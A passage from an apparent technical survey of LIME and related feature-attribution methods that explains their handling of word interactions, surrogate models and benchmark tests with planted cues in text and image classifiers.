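When "very" occurs m = 4 times, the anchor "good" has a precision of 0.938, which is below the 0.95 threshold, so the anchor must also include "very". At m = 5 the precision is 0.969, and "good" passes alone. With a threshold of 0.99, "good" would pass alone from m = 7. The model's output still depends on "very" in these cases, because deleting every occurrence changes the output to 0. LIME avoids this problem by deleting all the occurrences together.

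Repetition can also produce anchors containing words that the model ignores. If the restaurant review contains "food" four times and the other two words once each, the model outputs 1 for about 95.3% of random copies, so even "the" passes the threshold. The exhaustive search would still choose "food", whose reliability is 100%, but the default software does not look for the most reliable of the shortest sets. Lopardo and colleagues found "indie" in four anchors over 100 runs on a logistic model that gave the word a coefficient of zero.

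For linear classifiers, LIME's weight for a word grows with the number of times it occurs. Anchors adds words in order of their coefficient times the part of TF-IDF that measures how rare a word is in the collection, so repeating a word does not move it up the order. Anchors also leaves out words that count against the prediction, even if the model gives them large negative coefficients.

### Adding products to the surrogate

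A surrogate can distinguish these rules if it has a term for two words together. For a document with two words, it becomes

β_0 + β_1 z_1 + β_2 z_2 + β_12 z_1 z_2.

There are four possible copies and four coefficients, so the surrogate reproduces any model exactly, whatever the bandwidth:

| Rule | β_0 | β_1 | β_2 | β_12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| or | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

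Each single-word coefficient gives the word's effect when the other word is missing. For "or", the coefficient of "awful" is 1, but in a review that also contains "broken", the effect of deleting "awful" is 1 − 1 = 0. For "and", both single-word coefficients are zero, although the model needs both words.

The number of terms grows quickly. A 30-word review has 435 pairs, so a surrogate that includes every pair has 466 coefficients. Adding every group of three words brings the total to 4,526, almost as many as LIME's 5,000 copies. A review with 300 distinct words has 44,850 pairs.

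Pairs are not always enough to reproduce a rule, either. The restaurant rule contains a product of three words. If the software keeps each word with probability 1/2 and weights all copies equally, a linear surrogate accounts for 73% of the variation in the rule's output, and a surrogate with all pairs accounts for 93%. The product of "about" and "everything" gets a coefficient of 0.5, and the product of "food" with each of them gets −0.5, so the pairs correctly show that the first two are partners and "food" is a substitute. But the linear surrogate already gives weight to only the right three words, so adding pairs improves fidelity without improving recovery.

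### Searching for a few important products

Recent methods avoid listing every product by assuming that only a few matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods with one score per word credit "never" and "fails" separately and miss their combination. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to mask, so that each large interaction leaves a pattern in the outputs that identifies its words. It can handle about 1,000 input features.

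Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a sentiment classifier and on a language model that answered questions about long passages. They measured R² on 10,000 random copies of each input, and SPEX improved on methods with one score per input by up to about 20%. They also report a "recovery rate", which measures agreement with the sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for answering a question. This differs from recovery as used here, because a model may answer correctly from other sentences or from memory.

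In another test, GPT-4o mini answered a modified trolley problem incorrectly 92.1% of the time. The trolley was heading away from the five people, so there was no reason to pull the lever. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This explanation is more informative, but nobody knows which words the model actually relied on.

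SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for an input with 100 features. In language models, if a group of words has a large interaction, its smaller subgroups usually do too. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used this regularity to cut the number of queries about tenfold. It fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked copies of the input, then extracts the interactions from the trees. On four datasets, with 1,000 test copies per input, its surrogates were about 15% to 25% more faithful than linear surrogates fitted with the Lasso.

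Butler and colleagues also removed the features that each method ranked as most influential. Removing ProxySPEX's top features changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by methods that give each feature a single score. This test measures recovery more directly than R² does, because it changes the features themselves. It still favours features that together have a large effect on the output for one input, and it could miss a word if another word duplicates its effect.

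The exclusive-or lacks the regularity that ProxySPEX relies on. When the software masks half the words at random, neither "not" nor "bad" has any average effect alone, so splitting on either word first doesn't improve the fit of a tree that chooses one split at a time. Richer surrogates can also be hard to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to preserve the fidelity of their surrogates, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions by hand can be slow.

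### Trees and splines as surrogates

A decision tree can express a rule without a separate coefficient for every product of features. A tree with four leaves reproduces the restaurant rule exactly, using tests on the three words. But the review's path through the tree may test only "food", or only "about" and "everything", depending on which of the equivalent trees the software builds.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit an ordinary tree to the altered copies and convert it into a small neural network. They then replace its abrupt splits with smooth ones and adjust them to match the black box more closely. They compared three surrogates on eight tabular datasets, with a neural network as the black box. These are the R² scores for four of the datasets:

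| Dataset | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural tree had the best fidelity on seven of the eight datasets, and the linear surrogate had the best on Ames Housing. Trees represent sums inefficiently, since a tree may need 1,024 leaves to copy a model that adds up separate scores for ten words.

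The more flexible surrogate was also less stable. On the Digits data, the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs was 0.98 for the linear surrogate and 0.82 for the neural tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation may help users discover a more faithful explanation. But it is a drawback for someone who wants to know which features the model uses, because the fixed model uses the same features in every run.

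*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) uses splines, which join straight segments at bends and can multiply features together. It also draws copies from a ball around the input instead of weighting distant copies less. The paper tested five tabular datasets, three types of classifier and six neighbourhood sizes, measuring the error on 50,000 fresh copies. The average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. But LEMON, which uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate, already had an error 47% lower than LIME's, so much of the improvement came from the sampling. The 32% reduction relative to LEMON better measures what the splines added. For text, the bends would add nothing, because a presence indicator has only two values, so any gain would have to come from the products.

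All these scores measure fidelity, not recovery. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) instead compares estimated interaction scores with exact ones, which it computes by trying every subset when there are at most 25 features. This tests whether the software calculates a chosen score accurately, but even the exact score can be zero for a feature the model uses, as it is for the exclusive-or.

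*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) tests recovery more directly. It uses eight input features and eight functions with known structure, such as x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3 x_4. It first explains each function itself, so any error must come from the explanation method. It then trains a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network on noisy samples from the function and explains those models. Errors here can also come from the trained models, which may have learned interactions that the original function lacks.

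## Tests on models whose features are known

To measure how well an explanation recovers the features a model uses, researchers need to know those features already. They can use a model simple enough to read, or train a network on data in which a planted cue determines the label. In text models simple enough to read, LIME usually finds the words the model uses. In neural networks, it reliably finds a planted cue of one word but often misses one word of a two-word cue.

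### The recall test of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, limiting each classifier to ten features for any one review. They could therefore list the features behind each prediction and compute the fraction that appeared among LIME's ten words. On 400 test reviews per dataset, this recall averaged more than 90% for both kinds of classifier.

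Greedy removal, which deletes the most influential word at each step, did much worse on the trees, because removing one word often doesn't change the prediction. A method that took gradients from a smooth approximation of the whole classifier also had low recall. LIME's result is well above chance, since ten words picked at random from a review with 100 distinct words would include only a tenth of the words the classifier uses, on average.

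The test is a weak check for false positives, since a list of ten words can have perfect recall even if the model uses only a few of them. The researchers also drew 15,000 copies per explanation and tuned LIME's settings by cross-validation, so users who keep the software's default settings may get worse results.

Another of their experiments does penalise some false positives. The researchers marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user made the same judgement from LIME's linear model alone. LIME gave the best combination of precision and recall for every classifier tested, including a random forest and a support vector machine. But removing a wrongly listed word with a small weight rarely changes the linear model's prediction, so only false positives with large weights would have lowered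 the score.

### Overlap with a logistic model's top words

A logistic model on TF-IDF numbers also ranks the words, since each word contributes its coefficient times its TF-IDF value. Lopardo and Garreau used this ranking to score LIME and Anchors. For each review, they took the N words with the largest contributions and the N words that the explainer put on top, then divided the number of shared words by the number that appeared on either list. These are the averages over three sets of reviews:

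| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Anchors | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Because both lists have the same length, a wrong word lowers the score as much as a missing one, which corrects the main weakness of the 2016 test. However, N was the number of words in the anchor for that review, and many anchors were probably very short. LIME's scores on Yelp have a standard deviation of 0.22, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.95, so nearly every score must have been 0 or 1. Longer lists would often overlap partly and score in between, so the zeros probably came from one-word lists. The test mainly shows that LIME puts the model's top word first, and it gives less evidence about the fourth or fifth word.

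Anchors' low scores are not necessarily errors, because a word can be enough for a prediction without being the word that contributes most.

### Slopes and contributions

Two benchmarks on interpretable models rank LIME and SHAP in opposite orders. *OpenXAI* (2022) treats the coefficients of a logistic regression as the correct explanation. On German credit data, LIME scored between 0.837 and 0.995 on six measures of agreement with the coefficients, while SHAP scored between −0.001 and 0.505. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) compares explanations with the amount each feature adds to the output. SHAP did best on all the datasets and models tested, often by several orders of magnitude.

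The standards differ, so both results can be right. Suppose a score rises by 5 for each credit card and by 1 for each year of age, and a customer has the average number of cards but is 20 years older than average. Cards have the larger coefficient, or slope, but they add 0 to this customer's score relative to the average customer's, while age adds 20. Enouen and Liu call this contribution a "height" and argue that tests based on slopes are ill-posed for SHAP, which was never meant to measure local sensitivity.

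This disagreement mostly disappears for text. A word's presence indicator can only go from 0 to 1, so the word's slope in a linear surrogate equals its contribution. For tabular data, the user has to know whether an explanation shows slopes or contributions.

LIME can fail on additive models in other ways too. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) takes the true scores from the log odds of logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are sums over the features, and applies the explainers to the same log odds. *evaluating local explanations with mias*, a summary of work on the same problem, reports that LIME and a version of SHAP were faithful for linear regression but not for logistic regression or Gaussian naive Bayes. In Gaussian naive Bayes, each feature generally adds a curved function of its value to the log odds, which a straight line can fit badly.

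Such errors need not affect which features LIME selects. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, the weight LIME gives each feature in the large-sample limit depends only on that feature's function, whatever its shape. Unused features therefore get no weight in that limit, although the sizes and ranking of the other weights may still disagree with a chosen standard.

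When a model's features interact, there may be no agreed standard for judging an explanation. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out that a non-additive model has no unique additive explanation. In the 2023 benchmark, every explainer's output diverged further from the derived ground truth as the number of features and the order of the interactions increased. This growing divergence reflects both error and the benchmark's choice of how to divide an interaction among the features involved.

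### Comparison with formal explanations

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, start from minimal sufficient sets, the smallest groups of features that guarantee a prediction whatever values the others take. A feature's formal attribution is the share of these sets that contain it:

formal attribution of j = (number of minimal sufficient sets that contain j) / (number of minimal sufficient sets).

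They trained boosted trees on 11 tabular datasets, computed all the sets for each test prediction, and compared the resulting ranking with those of LIME and SHAP. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. LIME's average tau ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 across the datasets and SHAP's from −0.39 to 0.27. For two logistic regressions that predict software defects, LIME scored 0.05 and −0.08.

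Yu and colleagues call the attributions from LIME and SHAP "quite erroneous", but they note that this conclusion depends on accepting their measure as the correct one. For the restaurant rule, the minimal sufficient sets are "food" alone and "about" with "everything". Their measure gives each of the three words 0.5 because each is in one of the two sets. Both explanations identify the right words, but LIME ranks "food" first because it affects the output more often.

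The orders can even be reversed when the model is a simple sum with a threshold. Suppose a model flags a review if its words' scores total at least 51. In one review, one word scores 35, one scores 20, three score 15 each, and the rest score 0. The five minimal sufficient sets are the 35 with the 20, the 35 with any two of the 15s (three sets), and the 20 with all three 15s.

| Word's score | Formal attribution | Copies in which the word changes the output, with a coin toss for each word |
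|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.80 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.40 | 31% |
| 15 (each) | 0.60 | 19% |

Formal attribution ranks the words worth 15 above the word worth 20, although replacing a 15 with the 20 can only help reach the threshold. LIME ranks the 20 higher at every bandwidth above zero, because the model's average output is higher on copies that keep it. Yu and colleagues also define a version of formal attribution that gives more credit to members of small sets. Its restaurant ranking agrees with LIME's, with 0.5 for "food" and 0.25 for each of the others, but in the threshold example it still ranks the words worth 15 above the word worth 20.

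Another difference is that formal attribution explains the label, while LIME normally explains a probability. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a small set of boosted trees predicts that a person earns less than $50,000 because the trees' total, −0.407, is below zero. The person's education and working hours guarantee this label, but changing the other features could raise the total to −0.001. Yu and colleagues consider LIME and SHAP mistaken in giving weight to the person's relationship status within the family, which is in no minimal sufficient set. If that feature accounts for some of the rise, however, the weight correctly describes the score.

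The comparison also takes absolute values of LIME's and SHAP's weights, so a feature that counts strongly against the prediction ranks high even though it may belong to no minimal sufficient set. For these reasons, the low correlations are evidence that LIME measures something different from formal attribution. They would be evidence of failed recovery only if LIME gave weight to features that never affect the model's output, which a comparison of rankings does not test.

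*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used explanations of rule-based credit models as predictors. Any applicant who matched the explanation of a positive decision was predicted to receive a positive decision too. Explanations taken from the models' own rules produced no false positives, while LIME's had false positive rates of 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3% on three datasets. An explanation can produce false positives even if it contains only features the model uses, because omitting one condition of a rule can make it match applicants the model rejects. These errors matter to anyone who needs a guarantee that matching applicants will get the same decision.

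### Planted cues in images

Researchers can't read the rule a neural network has learned, but they can control what it has to learn by choosing its training data. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, with snow behind every wolf and none behind the huskies. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible feature and ten trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and three trusted the model.

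This experiment tests whether people can learn from an explanation, and the cue was easy to see. It also leaves some doubt about which features the classifier used, because it could in principle have used the animals as well as the snow. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, remove this doubt by giving each photograph of a bird a random label, then altering the photographs with one label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. Nothing else in the picture predicts the new label, so a network that is right more than 95% of the time must rely on the altered region.

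Zhou and colleagues trained 100 such networks, of which 70 passed that threshold, and measured the share of total absolute attribution that fell inside the region. The share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods they tested, including LIME, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% a random map would have scored.

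The measure penalizes LIME heavily because it adds up many small errors. For the restaurant rule, LIME's weights for the three words the rule uses total about 0.97. With sampling noise of 0.01, the absolute weights of 27 ignored words would total about 0.2. LIME would therefore score only about 82%, even though it ranks the three used words first.

Other failures in the experiment are more serious. A network can label a picture correctly because it has no watermark, and the methods often detected a watermark's absence less well than its presence. LIME works by removing patches of the image, so it cannot easily add a missing watermark. Text LIME likewise cannot easily add words that a document lacks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that dividing the image into patches may also cause LIME to miss a faint alteration.

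### Planted cues in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in three sets of texts: short film reviews (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They used made-up tokens such as "#0" and "#1", which never occur in the original texts, and tested three types of cue:

- One token determines the label by itself.
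- One token determines the label, but only if a companion token is also present.
- Two tokens determine the label by the order in which they occur.

The researchers added enough altered examples to make each dataset 20% larger, then trained BERT, a transformer like current language models, and an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word. They also put single tokens from the two-token cues into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the networks would be less likely to treat the altered examples as a different kind of text. On test texts that all contained a cue, these networks were right at least 99.7% of the time. Networks trained on the original data were right half the time, so only the cue could account for the difference.

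Bastings and colleagues then checked how many of the cue's tokens were at the top of LIME's ranking, looking at one position for a one-token cue and two positions for a pair. These are the shares that LIME found with 3,000 copies, replacing removed tokens with an "unknown word" token:

| Network | Cue | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | One token | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT | Token with companion | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
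| BERT | Ordered pair | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| LSTM | One token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | Token with companion | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| LSTM | Ordered pair | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

LIME almost always finds the token when a model relies on only one. It scores 0.59 when the model relies on a pair, which is poor because it could score 0.5 by always finding one token and missing the other.

The theory for conjunctions predicts a better result. If a network used a pair as a clean "and", each token would get a weight of about 0.63 at LIME's default bandwidth, far above the sampling noise in a short review. The shortfall cannot be mainly due to too few copies, because going from 1,000 to 3,000 raised the scores only slightly. The review's own sentiment could also contribute, since a positive review stays positive after the cue is gone, but Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when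 they chose cues that contradicted the original label.

A likelier explanation is that the networks follow the planted rule on whole texts but not on LIME's fragments. The results for different replacement tokens also suggest this. The "unknown word" token worked better than BERT's mask token in almost all settings, and deleting tokens was worse on average than either. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the mask token did badly because BERT had not seen it while learning the task.

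Information about both tokens was available inside BERT. A method that uses the size of the network's gradients scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on BERT for all nine combinations of dataset and cue, but only about 0.5 on two-token cues in the LSTM, where LIME did better. Bastings and colleagues conclude that success on one network or type of cue does not guarantee success on another. Their results come from a single training run of each network, and made-up tokens that perfectly determine the label are easier to detect than most real shortcuts.

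Attention weights can also fail to identify the features a network uses. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with attention learned the labels with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. In that run, the articles received 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. Zhou and colleagues did not test LIME on these texts.

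### Language models and their context

When a language model answers from documents in its prompt, a user may want to know which sentences it relied on. *ContextCite* (2024) uses a linear surrogate to find out. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), the software repeatedly removes random sentences from the context, each time computing the probability that the model would give the same answer. It then fits a linear model with one weight per sentence.

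Unlike LIME, ContextCite decides independently whether to keep each sentence, does not weight the altered contexts by distance, and explains the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability p. A long answer can have a very low probability, and a fall from 2% to 1% changes the probability by only 0.01 but lowers the logit by 0.7. The fit uses the Lasso, which sets most weights to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same type of surrogate to single tokens and justifies the Lasso on the grounds that a model often relies on only a few sources. If so, the fit can need fewer altered contexts than there are sources.

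*ContextCite* tested this assumption with the language model Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each from a news dataset and a set of search questions. It counted a source as relevant to a statement in the answer if removing it alone changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. Few sources usually met this threshold, but the count could be an underestimate because removing one source at a time misses redundant ones. The surrogate also predicted the effect of removals well after a small number of queries, which is a result about its fidelity.

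Suppose two passages both contain the answer, and the logit is 3 if the input includes at least one of them and −3 if it includes neither. Removing one passage has no effect, so single removal gives both a score of zero. If each passage is randomly kept with probability 1/2, the best linear surrogate gives each a weight of 3. *AttriBoT* describes ContextCite's surrogate as an approximation to single removal, but here only the surrogate identifies the passages the model can use. Its weights would be marked as errors in a benchmark that uses single removal as the ground truth.

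Attention naturally produces redundancy because it combines words by taking a weighted average. For example, a small network might attend equally to "good" and "excellent", each with a value of 1, and attend to filler words, with a value of 0, only if both are missing. Its output is 1 with either word or both, but an additive surrogate that gave each word a weight of 1 would predict 2 for the whole text. No sum of separate word effects can reproduce this network exactly. LIME's weights would still identify both words, as they do for any disjunction. A larger transformer stacks many such averages with other non-linear steps, so one should not expect an additive surrogate to match it in general, though it may still match well for a particular text where only one source matters.

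### Scoring explanations without a known answer

Nobody has a complete list of the words an ordinary language model relies on, so testers use indirect scores. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) checked six such scores by deliberately damaging explanations and recording which scores got worse. One established score did not get worse when they shuffled an explanation. Measures that reward short or concentrated explanations gave the damaged versions better scores.

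They propose rebuilding the model's predictions from the explanation. For LIME, they multiply each coefficient by the feature's distance from its average, average the results over many inputs to get one curve per feature, and add up the curves. An explanation scores higher the closer this total is to the model's outputs on new data. Across 13 real and nine synthetic datasets, the best method depended on whether the features were correlated. SHAP scored best on real data with correlated features, while partial dependence plots, which show the average effect of one feature at a time, did slightly better than SHAP where features were independent.

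The test fits only a constant, so a powerful second model cannot compensate for a bad explanation. But it still measures fidelity on ordinary data, so an explanation that credits "Los" when the network uses "Angeles" could get a perfect score. Planted cues are the stronger test of recovery because researchers establish what the network uses before explaining it.

### How far success on readable models carries over

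There is a good argument that LIME's success on trees and logistic regressions should carry over to neural networks. LIME receives only outputs, so a tree and a network that give the same outputs on the altered copies get the same weights, whatever the network's size or design. A network that has learned to respond to one word will therefore get the same weights as a one-word tree. The near-perfect scores on single planted tokens are consistent with this.

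The argument holds only if the network follows the same simple rule on the altered copies as on real texts. A tree that tests for words does so by design, but a network trained on whole sentences may not, and the results for two-token cues suggest that BERT and the LSTM often do not. Hase and colleagues give an extreme example in which BERT is trained to classify single words, and a prediction is then explained by replacing the word with a mask token. The training data never contain that token, so the baseline output depends largely on the network's initial weights.

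Hase and colleagues' experiments on six text datasets also suggest that LIME has less of an advantage on transformers than on readable models. They looked for words that preserve the prediction when kept, or lower the model's confidence when removed. Given the same number of queries, LIME did not consistently beat a random search over sets of words. The comparison favours the search, because it directly optimises the reported score and LIME does not. The result still shows that the words LIME lists may be far from the set that most influences a network's prediction.

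Readable models also leave out much of what networks can learn. The tests on reviews used additive models and trees with few features, in which most words probably push the output in one direction. Few words in these models act like "not", which can reverse the effect of another word. An explainer could pass all of these tests and still miss an interaction such as exclusive-or.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial run before using an explanation method on a real model. A developer would train the same type of network on the same type of data with a planted cue, confirm that the network needs the cue, and check whether the method finds it. The trial should include the kinds of cue the developer is worried about. In the experiments by Bastings and colleagues on BERT, LIME succeeded at least 98% of the time when the cue was a single token but found only 59% of the tokens in one of the two-token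 cues, so a trial with only single-token cues would have missed this weakness.
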